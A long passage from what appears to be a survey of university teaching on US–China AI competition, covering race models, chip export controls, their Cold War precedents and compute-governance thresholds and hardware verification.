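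The model leaves out much that matters between states. In the model, every team knows how dangerous its choices are, but governments and companies disagree about the risks. Safety always slows a team down, although a more reliable system may also be more useful and sell better. Only the winner's precautions count, so the model can't represent an accident caused by a team in second place. The teams also don't steal from, bargain with or inspect one another. Finally, the model describes development teams, so treating a country as a single team ignores rivalry between its firms.

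The model also leaves out time, because the teams choose their safety once and cannot react to what others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. The outcome depends on how quickly each firm can see that the other has stopped. If each sees this at once, and both know that they are rational, both stop by the point where the proportional gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the added rate of risk. If each takes very long to find out, neither may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain.

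This is compatible with the finding that information is dangerous, because the two results concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues considered knowledge of how capable a rival is, which shows a team how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh considered knowledge of whether a rival has stopped, which makes it safer to stop as well. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can backfire by tempting each to wait for the other to stop first. When they trust each other very little, they always race to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may apply to the United States and China.

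*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions under which the threat of catastrophe does not stop a race. When being first brings a large advantage and all players would share the catastrophe, they may race however bad it would be.

### Does it matter who invents AI first?

In all these models, being first, or at least ahead, brings a large reward. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies China's technology policy, disputes this assumption for technologies like AI. Students in the 2021 Stanford session read his 2019 testimony on China's AI industry. Ding published his general theory later, in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

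Ding argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads it most widely, even if others invented it. This challenges the idea that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits. In Ding's view, a general-purpose technology brings its main benefits when farms, factories, hospitals and offices all use it, which can take decades. Spreading it that widely requires large numbers of competent engineers and technicians, and links between universities and industry, more than a small scientific elite.

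Ding tested this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had many skilled mechanics who could install and adapt machines across different trades, though its science was not clearly better than France's. In the second, Germany led in chemistry and dominated synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, helped by the training of mechanical engineers. In the third, Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But the United States stayed ahead. Its firms used computers across more of the economy, and its universities trained more people in computer science.

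The Japanese case is the most useful for a student of AI because Japan did win in the industries that commentators were watching. Judging the United States and China only by which has the best model would be a mistake similar to judging Japan only by those industries.

Scharre's history of industrialisation fits the theory. Between 1830 and 1890, income per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, while in Russia it rose by only 7 per cent. According to Rodriguez, Scharre has also come to describe AI as an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the organisation whose culture can absorb the technology. In 2018 Zwetsloot quoted an advisory board's finding that the Pentagon had "an innovation adoption problem". Adoption could also give other countries a role. A Chatham House paper (2026) on rising investment in military and dual-use technology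 discusses countries that compete by applying AI instead of pursuing the most advanced models.

If Ding is right, a government should put less effort into being first and more into technical colleges, common standards and help for ordinary firms that want to use AI. A related essay from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) advises countries to secure their place in global production networks and look past military narratives.

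The argument relies on only three historical cases, and each has other explanations. The United States in 1900 had a huge domestic market and plenty of natural resources, and Japan in the 1990s had a banking crisis and an ageing population. It is therefore hard to know how much diffusion contributed to the outcomes.

Invention and diffusion may also be harder to separate for AI than they were for machine tools. The owner of the best model can refuse to sell access to it, and a country without enough chips can't run AI across its economy no matter how many engineers it trains. That is part of the reasoning behind US chip controls.

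The most serious objection is about speed. Rendall and colleagues describe the possibility that AI systems will help build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. A country slightly ahead when this began could pull far ahead before its rivals had time to adopt anything, and the past two centuries would then be a poor guide. Rendall and colleagues also report the sceptics' answer, close to Ding's, that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement, production and everyday practice before they change an economy.

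AI could also weaken the mechanism Ding describes. If a model can do much of an engineer's work, a country may be able to adopt AI without first training a generation of engineers. That would speed up diffusion everywhere, and the advantage of good technical colleges might shrink. The theory is also mainly about economic power over decades. It applies less to a narrow military advantage, such as a model that finds flaws in an enemy's software, which could matter within weeks.

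Faster diffusion would not necessarily make competition calmer. Zwetsloot pointed out that if innovations spread quickly, states have less reason to invest in them, but they may also race harder because no state can build a safe lead.

### How far apart are American and Chinese models?

Two estimates from early 2026 put American models ahead by a modest margin. In January, the research group Epoch AI compared models by a combined score on many tests. It found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 reported that in March the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 per cent.

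A small difference in scores can go with a lead of several months, so the figures do not conflict. Epoch's measure is more helpful for questions about racing because it shows roughly how long a lead would last if the leader stopped making progress. Both comparisons predate the models released in the second half of 2026, and neither covers models that companies had not released. Rendall and colleagues call current assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often off target, and warn that rivals may therefore disagree about who is ahead.

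The value of a seven-month lead depends on the theory. In Ding's theory, it would matter little, because the economic effects of a general-purpose technology take decades and neither estimate measures how widely firms in the two countries use AI. If AI soon speeds up its own development, seven months could be decisive. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a narrow and visible lead is the most dangerous, because the leader can take few precautions before its rival has a reason to overtake it.

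## How do courses teach export controls on chips?

An export control is a law that requires a licence to send specified goods, software or knowledge abroad. Since 2022 the United States has used these controls to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Farrell's SAIS course covers chips or the theory behind the controls in at least five of its fourteen weeks, according to the reading list on Programmable Mutter. The questions for the last of these sessions are why chip production has become so contentious and whether there is any room for cooperation.

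### The usual readings

Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), a history of the semiconductor industry, is one of the course's two required books. Students read the parts on how production moved abroad, China's attempt to catch up, and the American response. Programmable Mutter's *The Political Economy of AI*, the syllabus for Farrell's other course, assigns only the chapter on how Intel lost its lead. Reilly lists the book as optional.

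The theory comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), an article by Farrell and Abraham Newman. Newcomers to a network tend to connect where most others already are, so a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can spy on what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The article's main financial example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. A state that fears such treatment has a reason to build its own network, so each use of a chokepoint may make the next one less effective.

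Both of Farrell's courses also assign a speech that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave in September 2022. Sullivan said that the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough for advanced chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The new controls on China came three weeks later. A government that wants the largest possible lead would not accept any level of Chinese progress, so China cannot get the controls eased by limiting its progress. In terms of the security dilemma, the speech gave Beijing little reason to see the policy as defensive.

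### From design to lithography

Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market for AI chips, designs them but owns no chip factory. Its engineers use specialised software, mostly from three firms. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips on silicon discs called wafers. South Korean firms supply most of the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Other companies assemble the finished parts into servers.

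The hardest step is lithography, which prints the circuit. A machine projects light in the pattern of the circuit onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. A chemical washes away part of the coating, and the factory etches or adds material in the gaps. The factory repeats this process for dozens of layers. Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. EUV machines produce this light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

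Chokepoints form because each step in chipmaking needs enormous investment and decades of know-how. A leading factory costs well over $10 billion, and a rival with that much money would still have to learn what TSMC's engineers know. Customers also prefer the best supplier, which can then spend more to stay ahead.

American firms are strong in design, software and several kinds of manufacturing equipment, but the two narrowest chokepoints are TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. The US government can't give either company orders directly, so it has had to influence them through diplomacy and through the American technology they use.

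### What the October 2022 rules did

In late August 2022 the US government sent Nvidia and AMD notices limiting their exports, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, followed with general rules on 7 October. It justified them by citing the use of advanced computing in weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses (BIS, 2022).

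The rules required a licence to send China any chip above certain performance limits, or a computer containing one. Officials would normally refuse the licence. ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists an exception to this presumption of refusal for manufacturing items going to American-owned sites in China.

The rules also restricted equipment for making advanced chips, including logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and below. These figures are now names for manufacturing generations, not measurements. The rules also limited how "US persons" could support Chinese chipmakers, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) explains. An American engineer could therefore need a licence to service a machine in an advanced Chinese factory, even if all the machine's parts were foreign.

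Finally, under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over some goods made abroad because their makers used American technology, software or equipment. For example, TSMC may need an American licence to ship a chip from Taiwan to a Chinese customer because it uses American machines, even if the chip never enters the United States.

The allies had their own interests. China accounted for 29 per cent of the Dutch company ASML's sales in 2023, according to *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, an early 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics. The Dutch government at first disagreed with Washington about which generations of chip to restrict. Early in 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to limit some of their exports of chipmaking equipment, and Farrell assigns an article on that deal.

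### Scoring a chip

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it crossed two limits, one on the speed of its links to other chips and one on its performance. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) gives the first limit as 600 gigabytes a second. The second was a performance score of 4,800. The score, now called total processing performance, is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The score includes length because many chips can do twice as many operations if each number is half as long.

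Nvidia's A100, from 2020, can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4 per cent over the limit. The H20, which Nvidia later designed for sale in China, can do 148 trillion, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, less than half the limit.

The table adds two other Nvidia chips and applies the general limits of 2022 and 2023 to exports to China.

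| Chip | Score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence needed under 2022 limits? | Licence needed under 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The A800 does arithmetic as fast as the A100 but has slower links, so Nvidia could sell it to China for about a year. In October 2023 BIS replaced the chip criteria, dropping the test of link speed and adding one of performance density, which is a chip's performance score divided by its area (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The new test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips that each scored just below the limit. The H20 passed it, with a density of about 2.9 when the limit for a chip with its score was 3.2.

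The score also omits memory speed. It measures arithmetic, which matters most in training. When a model answers users, the chip often has to wait for data from memory, and the H20 has faster memory than the H100, even though the H100 scores far higher.

In 2006 the US government abandoned an earlier formula for rating computers. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the formula did not distinguish well enough between machines built from cheap, widely available processors and specialised machines of greater military importance.

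### Policy from 2025 to late 2026

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with the easiest terms for close allies, quantity limits for most other countries, and refusal for states such as China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, the rule also covered the weights of some advanced models. Companies and allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

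Policy on sales to China changed even more often. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. A rule in January 2026 allowed officials to decide applications for such sales case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200's score is more than three times the limit that barred the A100 in 2022. A student who relied on Sullivan's speech would not expect the United States to allow the sale of such a chip to China in return for a share of the proceeds.

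Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the third quarter of 2026. It has since stopped shipping them and leaves them out of its forecasts, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy if the chips were in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. A US rule of 19 November 2026 aims to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a total score of 12 million. About 760 H100s or H200s would reach that total. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,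 because the government believes chips are being diverted to China from there.

The government has better reason to worry about smuggling than Nvidia once admitted. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares the two statements. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be about a million chips if each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The estimate could be well off because the trade is illegal,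 but even a tenth as many chips would be enough for several large data centres.

Days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies to verify who was using its chips and where, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

### Export controls on a model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against an AI model for the first time. It ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the dispute. The government's side said that a trusted partner had got around Fable's safeguards in a way that could help make a cyber weapon, and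 that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the partner had found only minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

The department did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein thought the department had probably relied on the deemed-export rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The October 2022 chip controls had exempted deemed exports. The theory fits a model's weights fairly well, but ordinary users receive only the model's answers, not its weights. US export law had not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of online software. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted it already went that far.

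The department lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The episode still had wider effects. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the administration's arrangements for new models as a licensing system in practice, although the framework is officially voluntary and the government had not published it. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign customers might decide not to depend on American AI. The theory of weaponized interdependence would predict such a reaction, and in this case the controls hurt allies as well as rivals.

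People also evade controls on access. According to Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, a network of resellers illegally sells China access to leading American models.

### CoCom and Wassenaar

The earlier attempts at technology denial that Sankaran teaches at Texas include CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement.

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work in Paris in 1950. The United States and its European allies wanted to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc, and later from communist China. CoCom rested on an informal understanding rather than a treaty, and by the end it had seventeen members, including Japan and Australia. The members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear items and dual-use goods. Each country issued its own licences, but exporting a listed item usually required every other member's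 agreement.

The members often disagreed about how long the lists should be. The United States wanted broad restrictions, while Britain and other trading countries wanted to sell more, and in 1954 the committee shortened the lists considerably. Enforcement was uneven. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for making ships' propellers, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter. Others pointed out that the submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived.

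The best precedent for export controls on chips is the Cold War controls on computers. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to base a family of computers on IBM's System/360 instead of continuing with their own designs. Copying gave them working machines, but they stayed years behind because IBM kept improving its own. CoCom's controls probably contributed to the lag, but so did a planned economy that gave factories little reason to improve their products, and historians cannot easily separate the two effects.

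CoCom closed in March 1994, after its main target had disappeared, and the Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China, and covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. The members agree on control lists by consensus, but each decides for itself what to export and to whom. They also have to update the lists as technology changes. In 2015, they raised the performance limit for computers, according to the US rule *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the need for Russian consent has made substantial updates difficult, and some members have adopted matching national controls outside the arrangement.

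Today's chip controls have a similar aim to CoCom, the Cold War committee that coordinated Western export controls, but no comparable committee runs them. The United States acts first and then tries to persuade the few governments whose companies supply key technology. Because there are so few of these suppliers, a small coalition may be enough, whereas CoCom had to monitor thousands of products from many suppliers. But allied firms have more to lose now, because they earn a great deal in China and sold little to the Soviet Union.

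The two cases also differ in how much damage a leak does. A few milling machines can make propellers for a whole fleet, but one smuggled server adds almost nothing to a country's computing power. Today's controls can therefore work despite small leaks, though not leaks as large as those SemiAnalysis describes.

Outside the sample, Sansot's *The Politics of Trade and Security* (2024), an online graduate seminar at the University of Georgia, teaches export controls to prepare students for internships and jobs in government, international organisations and industry. One week's readings are four studies of CoCom, but much of the course covers procedure, such as classifying a product and assessing who will use it and for what. Each student presents two violations from the BIS report *Don't Let This Happen to You*. Later, groups report on international bodies or aid programmes, and each student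 writes six to eight pages on an emerging issue.

The newest dated reading on the Georgia syllabus is from December 2021, before the first chip rules described here. The only reading whose title mentions AI is a 2019 newspaper article about Silicon Valley's fear of export restrictions. Students could still choose the chip rules for their final report or hear about them from guest speakers. They would probably know more than Farrell's students about how to apply for a licence, but they have fewer readings on whether the chip controls are wise.

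### Do the controls slow China down?

Critics often cite SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, as proof that controls encourage substitution. It makes chips of the 7-nanometre generation without EUV machines by using older machines to print a single layer in several exposures, which takes longer and leaves more room for error. In 2023 one of these chips appeared in a Huawei phone and caused alarm in Washington. But according to the analyst Gregory Allen, whom ICLE quotes, SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022. The October 2022 rules cannot have caused that, although earlier American restrictions may have. China had also announced its plan for self-sufficiency in chips, "Made in China 2025", in 2015.

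The number of chips SMIC can make is better evidence of the rules' effect. Allen reported that the controls had held its 7-nanometre production to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, when it had planned for hundreds of thousands. If both figures are right, the equipment controls kept China from making most of the advanced chips it had hoped to make. That shortfall matters more for AI than the phone does, because training and running models takes many chips.

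The case of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is more ambiguous. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that seemed to compete with one of OpenAI's best, and reported training costs of only $5–6 million. Sceptics noted that the figure left out research and staff. DeepSeek had used the H800, a chip with slower links that Nvidia made to comply with the 2022 rule. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between chips. Critics of the controls conclude that the company learned to do more with less because chips were scarce. However, an H800 did arithmetic about as fast as the unrestricted H100, so R1 is better evidence about the loophole in the 2022 rule than about the stricter rules that followed. DeepSeek's founder said that the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips.

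The case for substitution has since become stronger, at least in theory. In *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, Castellano (2026) argues that the restrictions give Huawei and other Chinese chip designers a market that subsidies never could. While Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's chips freely, they had little reason to buy Huawei's or rewrite their software for them. But Chinese designers still need factories that can make enough chips. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter and the size of the reported smuggling suggest that many Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's products in 2026.

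None of this shows how far Chinese AI would have got without controls. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese AI lags by seven months on average, but that could be true whether the controls kept China from catching up or made little difference. The controls' effect is even harder to judge because smuggling, rented chips and policy changes have meant that China never faced the full controls for long.

Much of the disagreement is about how soon the most important advances in AI will come. ICLE contrasts two forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected extremely powerful AI by 2026 or 2027. In that case, a chip shortage of a few years could limit how widely China uses such AI, even if it copies the models. If the most important advances instead take a decade or more, China may have its own supply chain by then, and the United States will have given up sales and created a competitor.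 Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says China will win in the long term "unless AI does something in the short-term".

Reilly assigns a 2025 article in which Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, proposes selling China finished chips but not the equipment needed to make advanced ones. China would then remain dependent on foreign suppliers, and its own chip industry would have less demand to support it. The drawback is that every chip sold immediately adds to China's computing power, which is what people who expect rapid AI progress most want to prevent. Chinese leaders might also keep replacing foreign chips with domestic ones anyway, since they have seen the United States stop sales at short notice.

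Thompson raised another objection, which is especially relevant for students of war. Both China and the United States have depended on TSMC, so both would suffer badly from a war that destroyed its factories. If China can no longer buy TSMC's best chips, it has less to lose from attacking Taiwan, while American companies still have a great deal to lose. The effect is only partial, because China also needs the simpler chips that Taiwan makes for cars and appliances, and Chinese leaders would have to consider many things besides chips before starting a war.

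## What is compute governance, and how is it taught?

Compute governance means using control over, or knowledge of, computing hardware to steer AI development. One form is export controls on chips, which target a rival state. A government can also use hardware to oversee companies at home, for example by making them report very large training runs. Courses on rivalry between states tend to focus on export controls, while courses on governing AI also cover oversight of companies.

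### Why hardware attracts regulators

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compared compute with the other things a developer needs and with the finished model, rating each on four properties.

| | Easy to detect | Easy to withhold | Easy to count | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
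| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Finished model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements, but the reasons for them are fairly concrete. A data centre used for frontier training may draw more than 100 megawatts, and by one estimate only about 140 of that size existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can cut off a user, and two users cannot have the same computing time at once. Published algorithms are much harder to withhold. For example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Officials can also count chips and look up their speed and memory. Very few firms make the most advanced chips.

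The low ratings for finished models explain why Sastry and colleagues want governments to oversee training as well as use. One copy of a model can run on little hardware, so a regulator is unlikely to find every copy. A single copy could also do widespread harm, for example by helping someone design a pathogen.

### Seeing, allocating and enforcing

Sastry and colleagues identify three uses of compute in governing AI: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is training large models. Cloud companies could report their biggest customers, or governments could keep an international register of AI chips. Allocation means influencing who gets computing power and for what. A government could give university researchers cheap access, try to slow AI progress overall, or join other countries in one large project. Enforcement means using hardware to make developers follow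 rules. Chipmakers could limit the links between chips so that nobody can connect too many, or a large training run could require digital approval from several parties.

Suppose a company rents 20,000 chips for three months. A visibility rule would require the cloud provider to report the rental to the government. Under an allocation policy, the government might reserve some of those chips for medical research. An enforcement rule would require the provider to refuse the rental if the company had broken safety law.

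A mistake under the enforcement rule could do more harm than one under the visibility rule, because it could stop legitimate work rather than just create paperwork for the company. Whoever controls the chips also gains power, and monitoring can expose personal data or commercial secrets. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend exempting small-scale computing and reviewing the controls periodically. They disagreed among themselves about which measures would be desirable.

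### How to estimate training compute

The best-known visibility rule is the training-compute threshold, which places extra legal duties on developers who use more than a set number of operations to train a model. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

Researchers commonly estimate the total number of operations used to train a model as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six.

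A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, therefore needs

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and this model reaches 63 per cent of it. The threshold in the US executive order of October 2023 was ten times higher, at 10²⁶, so the model reaches 6.3 per cent of that. Training the same model on about 24 trillion tokens would cross the EU threshold.

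A regulator can compare such an estimate with the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Training the example model would take about 33,000 of these chip-weeks. Chips rarely run at full speed, but at 40 per cent of full speed, 8,000 A100s would finish in a little over ten weeks. A company's claim to have trained the model in a week on 500 A100s would therefore be false.

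The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The US order required developers to notify the government and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, passed later that year, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

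### The case for thresholds and the case against

For their lecture on US law, Persily and colleagues assign Heim and Koessler's paper with a critical essay, Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). At the time of the essay, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which develops AI models.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction usually brings more abilities, and a more able model can usually do more harm, but each of these links is loose. They defend compute as a first filter because a developer can calculate it before training starts and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. Compute is also hard to game. With a given method, a developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold gets a worse model, whereas a developer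 may be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making it much less capable. Because large training runs are expensive, most universities and small firms stay below the threshold.

In their scheme, crossing the compute threshold triggers reporting and testing. The test results, rather than the operation count, then mostly determine which safeguards the developer needs. They compare this to the EU's law on online platforms, which requires any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess its risks.

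Hooker calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and says that no government has justified the number it chose. In July 2024, no model in public use exceeded the US threshold. On one public leaderboard, the best score among small models, those with 13 billion parameters or fewer, roughly doubled in two years, from 39 to 77 per cent. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion.

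That comparison is weaker than it looks because the laws measure operations, not parameters, and Meta trained its small model on far more text. By the six-times rule, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations and Falcon about 4 × 10²⁴, so Falcon, the weaker model, had 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. The example still supports Hooker's point that compute does not determine ability, but less strongly.

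Hooker also found gaps in how the rules measure compute. Developers often build on another developer's model, and it is unclear who should count the total compute. The US order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A developer could avoid it by keeping such data just under half of the training set. One model that exceeded the threshold by a factor of six did not seem clearly more dangerous than its predecessors.

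As an alternative, Hooker suggests a threshold that adjusts automatically. Each year, regulators would examine the models that score in the top 5 to 10 per cent on an index combining compute with other measures of risk. The EU already defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60 per cent of the median. But a company planning a training run could not know whether its model would be covered until other companies had reported theirs. Heim and Koessler consider it one of the main advantages of compute that everyone knows in advance who is covered, and Hooker's proposal would lose it.

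Both sides want regulators to test models, and neither would rely on compute alone, so they are closer than their titles suggest. They disagree about whether a fixed compute threshold is good enough for deciding which models to test first. A threshold will catch most dangerous models if most of them use a lot of compute, but if many fall below it, regulators may never look at them.

### What has changed since 2024

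DeepSeek's R1 is probably the best evidence for Hooker's argument. DeepSeek built it on V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the six-times rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. The threshold would therefore have missed the training run behind one of the strongest models of early 2025. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ operations and wrongly put V3 far over the threshold.

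Better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as the most widely discussed threat to rules based on compute. If the requirement fell by two thirds each year, an ability that first took 10²⁵ operations would take about 10²⁴ two years later, and a threshold of 10²⁵ would no longer cover it.

Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the answers of a large "teacher" model, can have the same effect. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a student could come close to its teacher's ability while staying under 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this. Its preamble counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, though it does not mention the teacher's own training. The Act also allows the EU to classify a model by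 other evidence, such as test scores.

The most fundamental change concerns inference, the computing a model does when it answers a user. Many newer models work through a problem at length before answering, and none of that computing counts as training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the training threshold could therefore become as powerful as one above it. Extra inference eventually stops helping, though, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much might waste most of it. A threshold that included inference would depend on how each customer used the model, which a regulator can't know when training ends.

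This problem weakens training thresholds more than it weakens compute governance as a whole, because long inference for many users also takes a lot of chips. The 2023 US order had a separate reporting rule for large computing clusters, whether their owners used them for training or running models, and a rule like that would still work.

Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, has also become dated. They reasoned that later stages usually added about 1 per cent, but developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

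Other developments favour thresholds. In 2024 critics could call them decorative because they covered almost no models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. The danger now is that regulators will have too many models to examine. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation. The Commission has reason to lower it as methods improve, but also to raise it as the number of models grows.

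*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds as a basis for requiring developers to register with the government. Thresholds are too crude to be a good basis for banning a model, but registration is a small burden even when the model turns out to be harmless. This is a good argument for keeping thresholds as a reporting rule, but it doesn't help with dangerous models that fall below them.

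### Chips that report on themselves

Thresholds rely on developers or cloud companies to report honestly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (Hodgkins, Petrie and colleagues, 2025) discusses building some of the checks into the hardware. A chip might report its location, how much computing it has done, or which other chips it is working with. Some designs would also enforce rules. The same tools could one day help states check each other's compliance with a treaty.

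Location verification is the most advanced of these ideas. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai takes at least 38 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in two milliseconds, the chip is not in Shanghai. A smuggler can slow the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key and putting it in a device near the server.

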